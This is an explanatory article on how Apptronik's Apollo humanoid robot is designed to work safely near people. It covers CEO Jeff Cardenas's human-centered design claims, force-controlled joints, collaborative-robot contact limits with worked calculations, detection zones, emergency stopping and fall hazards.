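# Jeff Cardenas on designing the Apollo humanoid to work safely beside people

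## Who Jeff Cardenas is and what he means by human-centered design

Jeff Cardenas is the co-founder and chief executive of Apptronik, a company in Austin, Texas, that makes a humanoid robot named Apollo. A humanoid has a roughly human upper body, on legs or a wheeled base. Apptronik wants Apollo to start in warehouses and factories, lifting and carrying boxes, and later work in hospitals, shops and homes. People already work or live in nearly all of these places, and a machine about as heavy as an adult could hurt them by striking them, trapping a hand or falling over.

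Since 2023 Cardenas has described in interviews how Apptronik plans to prevent this. The joints should yield on contact, sensors should slow or stop the robot when a person comes near, and the first robots should work apart from people. He also wants people to feel at ease around Apollo, and he says both aims come from what he calls human-centered design.

### Cardenas and the origins of Apptronik

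Cardenas came to robotics from business. He tried to start a mobile-app company, spent four years at the consulting firm Deloitte, and earned a master's degree in technology commercialization, according to Gallaga's profile for the University of Texas business school, *Apptronik Co-Founder Jeff Cardenas, BBA ’08, MSTC ’13, is Building Humanoid Robots*. He also worked as a commercialization consultant at the university's IC2 Institute. There he met Bill Welch, a retired Air Force general, who introduced him to Luis Sentis, a professor of aerospace engineering, and Nick Paine, a postdoctoral researcher in robotics. The four of them and Bill Helmsing founded Apptronik in 2016, according to The Daily Texan's *UT alumni lead humanoid robotics company Apptronik* (2018). The company spun out of the university's Human Centered Robotics Lab. Paine became chief technology officer, so when Cardenas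 talks about joints and controllers, he is usually describing work that Paine directs.

Paine and Sentis had already helped to build a humanoid called Valkyrie, with a team they joined at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2011 (NASA, *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines*, 2026). NASA entered Valkyrie in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency. In an August 2023 podcast interview (Koetsier, *Apptronik has a totally different approach to building humanoid robots*), Cardenas recalled that Valkyrie weighed 300 pounds and cost millions of dollars, and that he and his co-founders wanted to build a commercial version. Apptronik's first job was a NASA contract to develop liquid-cooled actuators. An actuator is the motor, transmission and sensors that move a joint. When it launched Apollo, Apptronik (2023) counted Valkyrie among more than ten robots it had experience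 building, although Valkyrie was NASA's project and older than the company.

Apptronik's exoskeletons are less famous than Valkyrie but more relevant to safety. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, and the company had built two full-body ones by 2023, Cardenas said in an interview in Fortune's *Meet Apollo, your new humanoid coworker* (2023). He told Demaitre, for *Apollo Humanoid From Apptronik Designed to Transform the Nature of Work* (2023), that his team learned about safety from this work. A fence or a sensor can keep a person away from a robot arm, but the wearer of an exoskeleton touches the machine the whole time, so any excess force goes straight into a limb.

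### Three generations of Apollo

Apptronik unveiled the first Apollo on August 23, 2023. It stood 5 feet 8 inches tall, weighed 160 pounds and could lift 55 pounds, and the company expected its swappable battery to last four hours (Oitzman, *Apptronik unveils Apollo humanoid robot*, 2023). Cardenas called this robot an alpha unit in a launch-day news story that Apptronik reposted on its site. He planned a commercial launch for the end of 2024, but in mid-2026 he still described the company's current robot as a prototype.

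Apptronik's current robot is Apollo 2. The company had it in use from February 2025 but first showed it publicly on June 30, 2026, in *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026), a press release about a training site of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin. Apollo 2 comes with legs or on a wheeled base. Apptronik uses it mainly to collect data for the AI models it develops with Google DeepMind, partly while people steer the robot remotely. In another interview from around that time, Koetsier's *Apptronik CEO on Apollo 3, Robot Park, and Google DeepMind*, Cardenas called Apollo 2 a prototype for pilots and data collection, and said the same of nearly every humanoid on the market.

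Apollo 3 is to be the first product. Cardenas promised "a mature, early product, but still a product" and said its approach to safety would be unique, with "safe perception" as one element. He did not explain the term in that interview. The latest news, from November 2026, is that the logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollos over four years if trials that begin in 2027 meet agreed targets, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In that announcement, Cardenas again described the robots as "designed from the start for thoughtful collaboration with people."

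So Cardenas's statements about safety in these interviews concern different machines. In 2023 he was talking about Apollo 1. By his interviews in late 2025, Apptronik was already running Apollo 2, which the public had not seen, and some of his 2026 statements are about a robot the company has yet to release.

### Caged robots, cobots and the case for a collaborative humanoid

Factories traditionally put robot arms behind fences because conventional industrial arms use position control. The controller compares each joint's position with the one the program specifies, and drives the motor to close the gap. If something blocks the arm, the gap stays open and the motor pushes harder, up to its limit. This suits a welding line, where the arm has to return to the same point thousands of times a day, but it is dangerous for a person who leans in, because the controller responds to a shoulder as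 it would to any other obstacle. The usual remedy is a workcell, an area separated from people by barriers or sensors, with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it.

Unlike caged arms, collaborative robot arms, or cobots, can share space with people, usually because they limit their own force or speed. Many cobots detect unexpected contact and then stop or give way. One way to achieve this is force control, which regulates how hard a joint pushes and so lets it yield. The tradeoff is that cobots generally move more slowly and carry less than caged arms. Their safety also depends on the task, since even a gentle arm can cut someone if it holds a blade.

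In the 2023 interview with Koetsier, Cardenas placed Apollo in this line of development. He said collaborative robots, which he called "human safe robots," arrived in 2004. By 2010 computers and batteries were good enough for mobile robots to find their own way around, and by 2016 machine learning let robots grasp objects intelligently. By his account, Apollo combines things that already work in production. He also discussed the Unimate, the first industrial robot, which an American company built and General Motors installed in the early 1960s. He drew the lesson that the United States lost its lead to Japanese and European manufacturers.

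Two decades ago, engineers made robot arms safe around people, but those arms were bolted to a bench or a floor and could become harmless by holding still. A robot on two legs has to keep balancing, and if it loses power it may fall on the person it was meant to protect. Cardenas's own history is tidier, and makes safety around people sound like the part that engineers solved first.

Demaitre reported that Apollo's force control is more like that of cobots than that of traditional industrial robots. Cardenas added that Apptronik had not designed the robot to be accurate to 0.2 millimeters. Two years later, in the podcast interview *Designing the “Good Robot”* (Heater, 2025), Cardenas said that older robots did structured work in which precise repetition mattered most, while the new ones would move about in changeable places with people around them. He saw no sense in starting from position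 control for that kind of work.

He has a commercial reason too. "Ultimately, humanoids have to be collaborative to deliver on the value proposition," he told Oitzman in 2023, meaning that customers would otherwise have no good reason to buy them. He made most of this argument in the 2025 interview. A humanoid is complicated, and a customer who needs only one task done can usually find a simpler machine. The customer pays for a robot that can do many tasks in a building laid out for people, without having to rebuild it. Cardenas said past robots often failed because companies had to change their sites to suit the robot and would do so only if it worked almost perfectly. A fence is one such change, and it also limits the robot to tasks inside the fence, so the owner cannot use the versatility they paid for.

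The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the word "ultimately." In the same 2025 interview, Cardenas said the first industrial robots could avoid many safety problems by working apart from people. A humanoid in a workcell might still pay for itself if there is enough varied work within reach. But it would compete with ordinary robot arms, which are faster and proven, and Cardenas warned in that interview against ending up with a complicated robot that does only one thing.

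### What "human-centered" means to Cardenas

The phrase came from the university lab. Paine explained it to The Daily Texan in 2018 as robots that live alongside people and make their lives easier and safer. In UT Austin's *Building Future Bots to Assist Astronauts and Boost Physical Strength*, Sentis, who directed the group, spoke of people's comfort, health, security and output. One of the group's projects was a humanoid that would prepare living space on the Moon or Mars and work beside the astronauts when they arrived. So the lab used the term to cover both what a robot is for and how it behaves near people.

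Cardenas uses "human-centered design" more broadly still, to describe the robot's purpose, which does not by itself settle how to engineer it. He told Heater that a few years into the company he became intimidated by how common these robots might become and by the ways it could go wrong. He decided this was a reason to stay in the field and try to shape it. He likes to think of Apollo as "the good robot," a helper that people design for the benefit of people, and he hopes that such robots will one day look after his parents.

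The rest of what Cardenas said was about how people react to robots. Heater remarked that Apollo stood out among humanoids because it did not look as if it would try to murder anyone. Cardenas replied that people have a certain feeling in front of one robot and asked, as he had long done half-jokingly, how they would feel in a room full of them. Apptronik now has such a room, called Robot Park. A spokesperson told Jones, for *Apptronik turns robot simulations into reality* (2026), that "hundreds" of the company's latest humanoids would operate there.

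Cardenas also has what he calls the kid test. Many of Apptronik's early staff were starting families when the company began, and they watched how their children responded to each robot. He said a small child is, in some ways, his target audience, and that he wants children to be excited by the robots and want to be near them. The test is informal, and these children had grown up with the robots.

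His model for this is Apple. He remembered feeling grateful when he got his first Apple product that somebody had cared enough to design it for a person like him, and he wants Apollo's users to feel the same. In a 2025 podcast, which Koetsier summarized in *Inside the race to build humanoid robots with Apptronik CEO Jeff Cardenas*, he said that Apptronik wanted to be "the Apple of robots." The comparison works for ease of use but is less helpful for safety, because a badly designed humanoid can do more harm than a badly designed phone, such as breaking someone's arm.

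Grace Brown, who runs another robot company, Andromeda Robotics, shares Cardenas's view that the industry has a problem with how its robots look. In *I’m a 25-year-old founder who loves robots but too many humanoids are* (2026), a commentary for Fortune, she called most of today's humanoids militant and creepy-looking, and singled out Tesla's Optimus. Like Cardenas, she sells robots and has a commercial interest in this argument.

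### How the idea shaped Apollo's face and screens

Apptronik hired argodesign, a design studio in Austin, for Apollo 1. Fast Company Middle East's *This NASA-backed robot is the droid coworker you’ve been dreaming of* gives the fullest account of the work. The designers tried hundreds of versions of the face over nearly a year. Convex faces looked like skulls. One version with dents in the cheeks looked like a monkey, which was charming but made the robot seem primitive. They settled on a hollow, concave head. Mark Rolston, the studio's founder, said the empty space made Apollo look lighter and more approachable. The designers also meant it to signal that the robot does not think as a person does. They covered some of the mechanisms with woven fabric.

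Apollo 1 did not speak. It had two round camera eyes, an e-ink display in the head that served as a mouth, and an OLED screen on the chest. The mouth was blank most of the time, but it could show a brief smile when a co-worker passed, a few words or icons, or three dots while the robot processed something. The chest screen showed the robot's name, current task and battery level. It was for reading only, and workers gave the robot instructions from a tablet or computer. "You're not going to poke and be touching the robot," Cardenas said in the story that Apptronik reposted.

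Apollo 2 communicates in more ways. Apptronik's product page, *Meet Apollo 2*, lists an LED mouth, coordinated lights, speech and the ability to listen, along with a chest display for status, battery, charging and task progress. Unlike a chest screen, speech and lights can reach someone standing behind the robot.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Apptronik has treated comfort and protection as separate matters. Its launch press release, which also ran as I-Connect007's *Apptronik Unveils Apollo, A Humanoid Robot to Redefine The Future of Work*, first mentions force control and "practical safety features," then presents the robot's looks as a way to make people comfortable. The Apollo 2 page also separates the two. The passage on lights and speech says people will feel "informed, confident, and comfortable," while another describes the zones in which the robot slows or stops.

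How safe a person feels near a robot may not match how safe they are. Someone may be frightened of an arm behind a locked fence, which cannot reach them, or relaxed beside a friendly robot that is about to drop a 55-pound box. Cardenas's main test of Apollo 1's appearance measured only fear. Apptronik had the robot stand silently behind a person and watched how the person reacted on turning around. People did not seem to feel threatened, Fast Company Middle East reported, based on tests with employees, collaborators and clients. The article gives no numbers, and all of these people had some tie to the company. Even a large trial with strangers could not have shown what would happen if the robot moved its arm as the person turned.

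Comfort has its own value, since workers who dread a machine may refuse to work near it. The status displays are more useful for safety than the friendly face because a worker who sees that the robot is about to start a task has a chance to step back. However, the displays help only people who notice them, and they don't stop the robot.

Friendliness could also do harm by leading people to trust the robot too much. A worker who sees Apollo 1 smile, for example, will probably assume that the robot has detected them and will avoid them. That assumption is dangerous unless the signal that triggers the smile also slows the arms. The kid test raises the same problem more sharply, because a child who loves the robot is likely to run up to it.

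Heater asked Cardenas how large metal machines could live with toddlers and elderly people without endangering them. Cardenas replied that Apptronik was still developing its answers, which was why he thought the home was "a tough road right now."

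## How force-controlled joints limit the harm of contact

In the launch release that I-Connect007 carried, Apptronik credited Apollo's cobot-like safety to a "unique force control architecture" but did not explain what was unique about it. The general method is well documented, partly because Nick Paine, now Apptronik's chief technology officer, published his university research on it.

Cardenas told Heater that rejecting position control as a starting point led his team to ask how to make a robot lighter, how to cool it, and which machines outside robotics already had the properties they wanted. Weight affects safety as well as performance, because a lighter arm hits less hard at the same speed.

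### The control loop

A motor moves a joint by applying torque, or turning force, measured in newton-meters (N·m). In a force-controlled joint, the robot's main controller calculates how much torque the joint should exert, and a sensor measures how much it is exerting. The joint's own controller adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference, and this cycle repeats many times a second.

Suppose a joint needs 5 N·m to hold up a forearm, and a person pushes the forearm down. The sensor reads more than 5 N·m, so the controller reduces the motor's torque, and the arm sinks until the reading returns to 5 N·m. A position-controlled joint would push back harder.

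A joint that yielded to everything could not do much work, so robots often combine the two methods. *Actuator Control for the NASA-JSC Valkyrie Humanoid Robot* (Paine, Mehling and colleagues, 2016) describes a mode called impedance control, which makes a joint behave as if a spring and a damper held it near a target position. The further someone pushes the joint from that position, the harder it pushes back. In one experiment, two arm joints were given a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian. Holding such a joint 0.1 radians (about six degrees) off target would take 10 N·m of torque. Half a meter from the joint, that is a force of 20 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a two-liter bottle of water. With ten times the stiffness, holding the joint at the same angle would take 200 N.

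How gentle a force-controlled robot is depends on its settings. The Valkyrie team moved toward stiffer joints later in the project because they were less affected by errors in the team's mathematical model of the robot.

### Springs, gears and inertia

Valkyrie measured torque with series elastic actuators, which have a spring between the motor and the limb. By Hooke's law, the torque in a rotating joint equals the spring's stiffness times its angle of twist. If a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N·m per radian twists by 0.01 radians, the joint is exerting 10 N·m. Tech Briefs describes a humanoid arm with a position sensor on each side of the spring, where the difference between the two readings gives the twist.

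The spring also helps with a problem that gears create. Paine (2014) reports in his doctoral thesis, *High-Performance Series Elastic Actuation*, that electric motors produce little torque for their weight at low speeds, at most about 6 N·m per kilogram without forced cooling. Robot builders therefore add gears. A 100:1 gear ratio multiplies the torque by about a hundred, minus losses to friction, but also makes the joint hard to push back.

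With a 100:1 gear ratio, someone who pushes the joint through one degree has to turn the motor's rotor through a hundred. The rotor must accelerate a hundred times as fast as the joint, and the gears multiply its resistance by another hundred. The rotor's reflected inertia at the joint is therefore its own inertia times the square of the gear ratio. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.00001 kg·m² has a reflected inertia of 0.1 kg·m² at 100:1, but only 0.001 kg·m² at 10:1. This is like adding 400 grams to the arm half a meter from the joint at 100:1, or 4 grams at 10:1.

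How much the rotor's inertia matters depends on the motor. The inertia of Valkyrie's arm about one shoulder joint ranged from 0.69 to 1.26 kg·m² as the elbow bent, so the rotor in this example would add little. A rotor with ten times the inertia would roughly double the total.

In a collision, the spring lets the limb stop while the motor is still turning, so the person at first feels the limb's inertia but not the rotor's. Paine presented this mainly as a way to protect the gears, but it also helps the person. It does not make the limb lighter.

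Another option is a low gear ratio with no spring. Such a joint has so little friction that a controller can regulate its force through the motor current alone. But it produces less torque for the same weight, which is a serious drawback in a robot that has to lift boxes.

### An experiment on Valkyrie's arm

Paine and colleagues tested their controllers on four joints of Valkyrie's arm. They commanded each joint to hold a constant torque of a few newton-meters. A person then grasped the forearm and moved it so that all four joints turned. The torque differed from its target by at most 0.63 N·m in the best joint and 2.2 N·m in the worst, which was less than 1% of each joint's maximum rated torque.

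The arm gave way to the person while each joint kept exerting almost exactly the torque the software commanded. This is good evidence that force control worked, but the person was holding the arm and moving it on purpose. The researchers did not measure what would happen if the arm struck someone.

Their percentages imply that the arm's maximum torques were about 65 to 290 N·m, and 290 N·m is enough to press with 580 N at half a meter from the joint. An accurate controller would deliver that force just as reliably if the software commanded it by mistake.

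Force control also had drawbacks. When the researchers raised the highest frequency at which one actuator could track torque from 30 to 82 cycles per second, its power use rose from 27 to 97 watts in one comparison. They also replaced the springs in Valkyrie's legs with rigid parts a few weeks before the 2013 DARPA contest, hoping to improve its walking. A humanoid may therefore need different actuators in its arms and legs.

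### Apptronik's actuators and what Apollo uses

Apptronik had built 35 models of electric actuator by the time it launched Apollo, according to its release. Cardenas told Koetsier in mid-2026 that the total was "nearly eighty iterations," though he may not have been counting models. He listed rotary, linear, liquid-cooled, series elastic and tendon-driven designs, as well as quasi-direct drive, the low-gear approach.

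Early on, Cardenas was enthusiastic about liquid cooling, which carries away heat so that a motor can work harder without overheating. He told Heater that it gave three times the power for the same size of motor. The company's first humanoid used cooling parts made for PCs. *Control of A High Performance Bipedal Robot using Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators* (2019), by Paine, Sentis and colleagues, describes a two-legged robot that combined liquid cooling with elastic parts to save weight and withstand impacts. Cardenas eventually judged liquid cooling "way too complex" for a first product, although he still thought it could make sense for certain joints.

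This history shows that Apptronik has experience with the main ways of building a force-controlled joint, but it does not show which one Apollo uses. Apptronik's *Our Work*, a web page about its robots, mentions series elastic actuators in Valkyrie and liquid cooling in an earlier biped and an exoskeleton, but does not name a type for Apollo. *Case study*, by the supplier Texas Instruments, mentions only "custom linear and rotary actuators." EtherCAT Technology Group's undated company profile, *Apptronik*, advertises long experience with series elastic actuators but does not connect them to Apollo.

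The missing detail matters because Apptronik's description could fit a joint with a spring, one with a low gear ratio, or one with a high gear ratio and a torque sensor, and these would behave differently in the first moments of a collision. Cardenas did tell Demaitre that the company's actuators had a third fewer components than traditional ones and ran 50% faster. The extra speed is useful for work, but an arm moving 50% faster carries 2.25 times as much energy into a collision.

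### Power and force limiting

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives engineers a method for deciding how fast a cobot may move if it might touch someone. Under this method, called power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, by accident or on purpose, if the force and pressure stay below the limits for that part of the body.

The calculation treats the body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes energy of F²/2k. As *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains, the specification assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision, ½μv², goes into the body part. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

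v = F / √(μk)

Here μ is the effective mass of the collision, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part (1/μ = 1/robot mass + 1/body-part mass). The specification allows estimating the robot mass in this formula as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) supplies the figures for the back of a hand. The stiffness is 75,000 N per meter, and the force limit is 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that. For the UR10e, a common cobot arm, the researchers calculated a top speed of 0.26 meters per second, which implies an effective mass of about 15.5 kg:

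280 / √(15.5 × 75,000) ≈ 0.26

At that speed the arm takes almost four seconds to travel one meter. If the hand could become trapped, the 140 N limit applies and the speed halves to 0.13 meters per second, as in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020).

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Under the formula, μ cannot exceed the mass of the lighter object, so a value of 15.5 kg means the researchers treated the hand as fixed in place. For a freely moving hand that weighs half a kilogram, the same formula permits about 1.5 meters per second. The robot's mass is also debatable. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, found that the simple estimate generally gives lower speeds than a calculation based on the arm's pose and the direction of impact.

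A rough calculation for Apollo 1 adds half the robot's 160-pound weight to a 55-pound load, giving an effective mass of about 61 kg. That would limit the robot to 0.13 meters per second near a fixed hand, even without trapping. The estimate is pessimistic because a blow from one arm would rarely have the whole robot's mass behind it. Apptronik could justify a higher speed by calculating the effective mass for each pose, but it would have to show that the calculation was right.

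The formula has no term for how well the joints yield. In this model, the force on a fixed hand peaks about 23 milliseconds after contact, and on a free half-kilogram hand after about 4. Valkyrie's controllers could follow torque changes at up to 70 cycles per second, or one cycle every 14 milliseconds. A joint like that could reduce its force during a slow squeeze, but the force of a sharp knock on a free hand would peak before the joint could reduce it much. Force control is therefore most useful against trapping and sustained pressure, while the harm from the first impact depends more on speed and mass.

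### Strength and sensitive parts of the body

A robot that can lift 55 pounds is strong enough to hurt someone. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told MIT Technology Review that a blow to the throat could badly injure a person even with a fraction of the force the robot needs to carry a load.

The same point applies to hands. Holding up 55 pounds takes about 245 N, not counting the weight of the robot's own arms, and the limit for a trapped hand is only 140 N. If Apollo lowered a full box onto a shelf where someone had left their fingers, the weight of the box alone could exceed that limit. The joints would sense the contact, but a hand can at first produce much the same reading as the shelf, where contact is expected.

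Joint sensors have other limits. They measure torque, so without further information they cannot distinguish a light push near the end of the arm from a hard push near the joint. They also do not measure pressure, which is much higher under the corner of a box than under a flat palm.

Cardenas acknowledged to Demaitre that humanoids might be safer than other machines in some places and harder to make safe in others. He said they had "far less inertia" than a robot that moves pallets. That comparison is fair for someone standing in the path of either machine, but unlike a pallet mover, a humanoid can swing a load at the height of a person's throat.

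However, Apollo could adjust its limits, lifting at full strength when nobody was near, then slowing down and softening its joints as a person approached. Researchers have developed both techniques for robot arms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) describes varying the stiffness of the joints to keep contact within the specification's limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods for keeping a safe distance while the person is far away and switching to power and force limiting when the person is close. This avoids the main drawback of force limiting alone, which is that the robot moves slowly even in an empty room.

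The robot then has to detect where people are. One method in that paper also requires the person's pose and the point of contact, and it assumes that the person is standing still. If a camera system misidentified a throat as a shoulder, or missed someone behind a stack of boxes, the robot would apply the wrong limit. The sensing therefore has to be as dependable as the force control. Texas Instruments says that its components will bring "functional safety compliance" to Apollo's actuators, meaning evidence that a protective function will work or fail safely, but reliable actuators cannot correct an error in locating a person.

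The weight of a load also restricts how far Apollo can lower its force limits. If a person approaches while it is carrying a 55-pound box, Apollo can slow down or put the box down, but it cannot lift with less force than the box's weight without dropping it. Stopping whenever someone comes near would defeat a humanoid's purpose, as Melonee Wise of Agility said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, because its main value is that it can go out and touch things.

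A contact test could settle much of this for particular tasks. Engineers would have Apollo strike and press on a force sensor as stiff as a given body part, varying the robot's speed, pose and load, and compare the readings with the limits. No such test of Apollo appears to be public, and neither the launch release nor Apptronik's account of its robots includes contact-force measurements. The planned GXO trials may produce some, since Robotics & Automation News reports that Apptronik and GXO will use the trials to validate the safety requirements for wider deployment.

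## How Apollo detects people, stops and handles falls

Force-controlled joints limit the harm when Apollo touches someone. Apptronik also gives the robot two detection zones to avoid contact. In 2023 Cardenas told Demaitre that Apollo slows when a person enters the outer perimeter zone and stops when they enter the inner impact zone. According to Oitzman, the robot would use vision and force sensing to do this.

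Apptronik said on its product page for the first Apollo that the robot paused when it detected "moving objects" in the impact zone. For Apollo 2, the company says only that an object in this zone triggers an immediate pause. Customers can configure how the robot behaves when people, equipment or obstacles enter the perimeter zone.

The change of wording could matter because a robot that stops only for moving objects might miss a worker who is kneeling still beside it. A robot that stops for every object would also stop for the box it is about to pick up, so it needs some way to ignore the area where it is working. A person's hand that reaches into that area then needs other protection, such as a limit on the robot's force.

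Apptronik calls the Apollo 2 zones "hardware-level," which suggests they work independently of the robot's AI software, but the company does not explain the term. It also gives no radius, reaction time or sensor type for either zone.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The zones resemble speed and separation monitoring, an established method in which a robot keeps far enough from people to stop before they reach it. The formulas for this method were originally in ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated them and tied them more closely to functional safety.

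*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical setup in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed while both fields are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the protective field ended 1 meter from the robot and the warning field ended at 3 meters, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2 meters away.

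Engineers calculate the protective distance from how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot is still. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the formula:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction and stopping times. The second is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

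Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 meters per second while the robot moves toward the person at 1 meter per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, and it travels 0.2 meters while braking. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Apollo:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 meters

The researchers added margins totaling 0.12 meters for a small robot arm, but a walking robot that carries its own sensors would probably need larger ones.

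The person's own walking accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1 meters, so a short stopping time is especially important. If the robot had already slowed to 0.5 meters per second and braked equally hard, it would stop in 0.2 seconds over 0.05 meters, reducing the distance before margins to 0.58 meters. Slowing the robot in an outer zone therefore allows the inner zone to be smaller, so the robot can keep working with people closer to it.

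The formula works only if the robot detects the person in time. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 meters away is already inside the 1.1-meter limit. A robot that cannot see around a corner has to approach it slowly or use sensors mounted in the building.

### Why stopping is harder on two legs

An ordinary robot arm can make an emergency stop by cutting power to its motors and applying its brakes. A biped needs its motors to balance, so the same action could make it fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap." Safety engineers conventionally assume that a machine without power is safe, but a walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill that its software has to maintain.

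Siemens researchers studied the problem with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that moved cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 meters. A light curtain, a set of light beams across an opening, guarded the open side. When something broke the beams, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop while keeping its balance. The robot was also meant to stand still if it lost the connection.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues cited a Siemens example of an emergency-stop button wired to a safety controller. In that example, registering the button press and deciding to stop would together fail dangerously about six times per billion hours. They could not give a figure for the G1's response, which depended on its balancing software and on a computer without a safety rating. An onboard laser sensor also stopped the G1 near obstacles, but they left it out of their safety case because they had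 not established its reliability. If Apollo's zones run on the robot itself, they would also need evidence of their reliability.

Balance affects stopping time too. A biped that receives a stop command with one foot in the air may have to finish its step first. An extra half second would add 0.8 meters to the distance in the example, not counting the robot's own movement. Another option is for the robot to lower itself. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

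### The energy of a fall

Apollo 1 weighed 72.5 kg. If its center of mass was about 0.9 meters above the floor, which is a guess based on its height, the robot could release at most about 640 joules by falling from a standstill:

72.5 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 640 J

This is an upper bound for an unloaded robot, because its center of mass would end up slightly above the floor and its joints would absorb some of the energy. A 25-kg box held a meter above the floor could add 245 joules.

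For comparison, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked a robot arm against contact limits of 0.49 joules for a hand and 1.6 joules for the torso. Those limits are cautious, and a person under a falling robot would absorb only part of its energy, but even 1% of 640 joules is four times the torso limit. Slightly softer joints would therefore not make such a fall acceptable.

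*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) counted 18 falls onto people among 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids (14.3%), compared with 15 events in which an arm or torso struck someone. These are shares of recorded events, so they do not show how often a humanoid falls per hour of work.

In 2023, Apptronik's approach was for Apollo to "curl up" if it tripped and began to fall. Oitzman described this as a way to limit damage to the robot and its surroundings. Curling up could also help bystanders by shortening the robot's reach. Apollo 1 stood 1.72 meters tall, so if it fell at full length it could hit someone well outside the 1.1-meter distance in the earlier example. An impact zone sized only for stopping might therefore be too small to protect people from a fall.

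### Experiments on falling robots

Apptronik's published descriptions of the curl-up response include no test results, but other researchers have tested similar behavior. In *SafeFall* (2025), Meng, Liu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict when a G1 could no longer recover its balance, and another to control how it landed. The predictor gave 0.41 seconds' warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls.

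In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the system cut the average peak contact force by 68%, from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. On a real G1, it cut the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) by 22%, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds, compared with a robot in a mode that resists motion. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they involve different measurements and the second baseline was harder to beat. The 22% is the better guide to what the method achieved on hardware.

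The fall training was designed to protect the robot. It penalized impacts to the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts to the torso, thighs and elbows, so the robot learned to brace with its elbows. That protects its cameras but could be worse for a person underneath. The network received data only from joint and motion sensors, so it could not steer the fall away from anyone. It also worked reliably only on nearly flat ground.

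A warning would not give a bystander much time either. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers about 0.65 meters in 0.41 seconds, and would first have to notice the alarm and react.

*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found in simulation that a robot that went limp, with its motors producing no torque, suffered higher accelerations and joint forces than robots that controlled their fall. Padding works even without power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested it in real falls, including some after a power loss, and found that it shrank the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimeters. These studies, too, measured damage to the robot, not injury to people.

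### Wheels or legs

Cardenas has acknowledged the risk of falls since the launch of Apollo. He told Demaitre that humanoids take up less space than pallet movers, "but they can fall over." He presented legs as partly an advantage for stability, since a humanoid could widen its stance instead of relying on a heavy base like that of an autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled robot that navigates on its own. But a heavy base is stable even with the power off, while a humanoid needs time and working motors to widen its stance.

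By mid-2026, Cardenas expected wheels to play the larger role at first. He told Koetsier that there would be "a lot of wheels, especially early on" in manufacturing and logistics, and that bipeds would excel in later markets. He still thought bipeds had "the highest ceiling" because they could work in the widest range of places. Apptronik had already offered to mount Apollo's upper body on a wheeled base in 2023. Cardenas now described wheeled fleets as a way to prepare for bipeds while bipeds matured, and said the company was piloting both.

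A stable wheeled base largely closes the gap that Ding and colleagues described, because the robot can brake, cut power and stay upright. It also makes stopping more predictable, because the robot has no step to finish. Cardenas mentioned longer battery life as another benefit.

A robot on wheels can still tip over. If its center of mass is 0.9 meters high and 0.25 meters behind its front wheels, it starts to tip when it brakes harder than 9.81 × 0.25/0.9, or about 2.7 meters per second squared. The robot in the earlier example braked at 2.5, and holding a box out in front would reduce the margin further. Designers can add weight low in the base to make the robot more stable, but a heavier robot carries more energy into a collision, which reduces the inertia advantage Cardenas claimed over pallet movers.

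Apollo's arms are just as dangerous when it is on wheels, and it could still trap a hand against a shelf, drop a box or fail to detect someone. But legs add a serious hazard and little obvious benefit for lifting boxes on a flat warehouse floor, so Cardenas's preference for wheels in early logistics work makes sense on safety grounds alone.

### What "safe perception" would require

Cardenas named "safe perception" as a priority for Apollo 3. In safety engineering, a sensor that protects people must detect them well on average, and its maker must also show how often it could fail dangerously, including without anyone noticing. ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability in performance levels from a to e. Level d, for example, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

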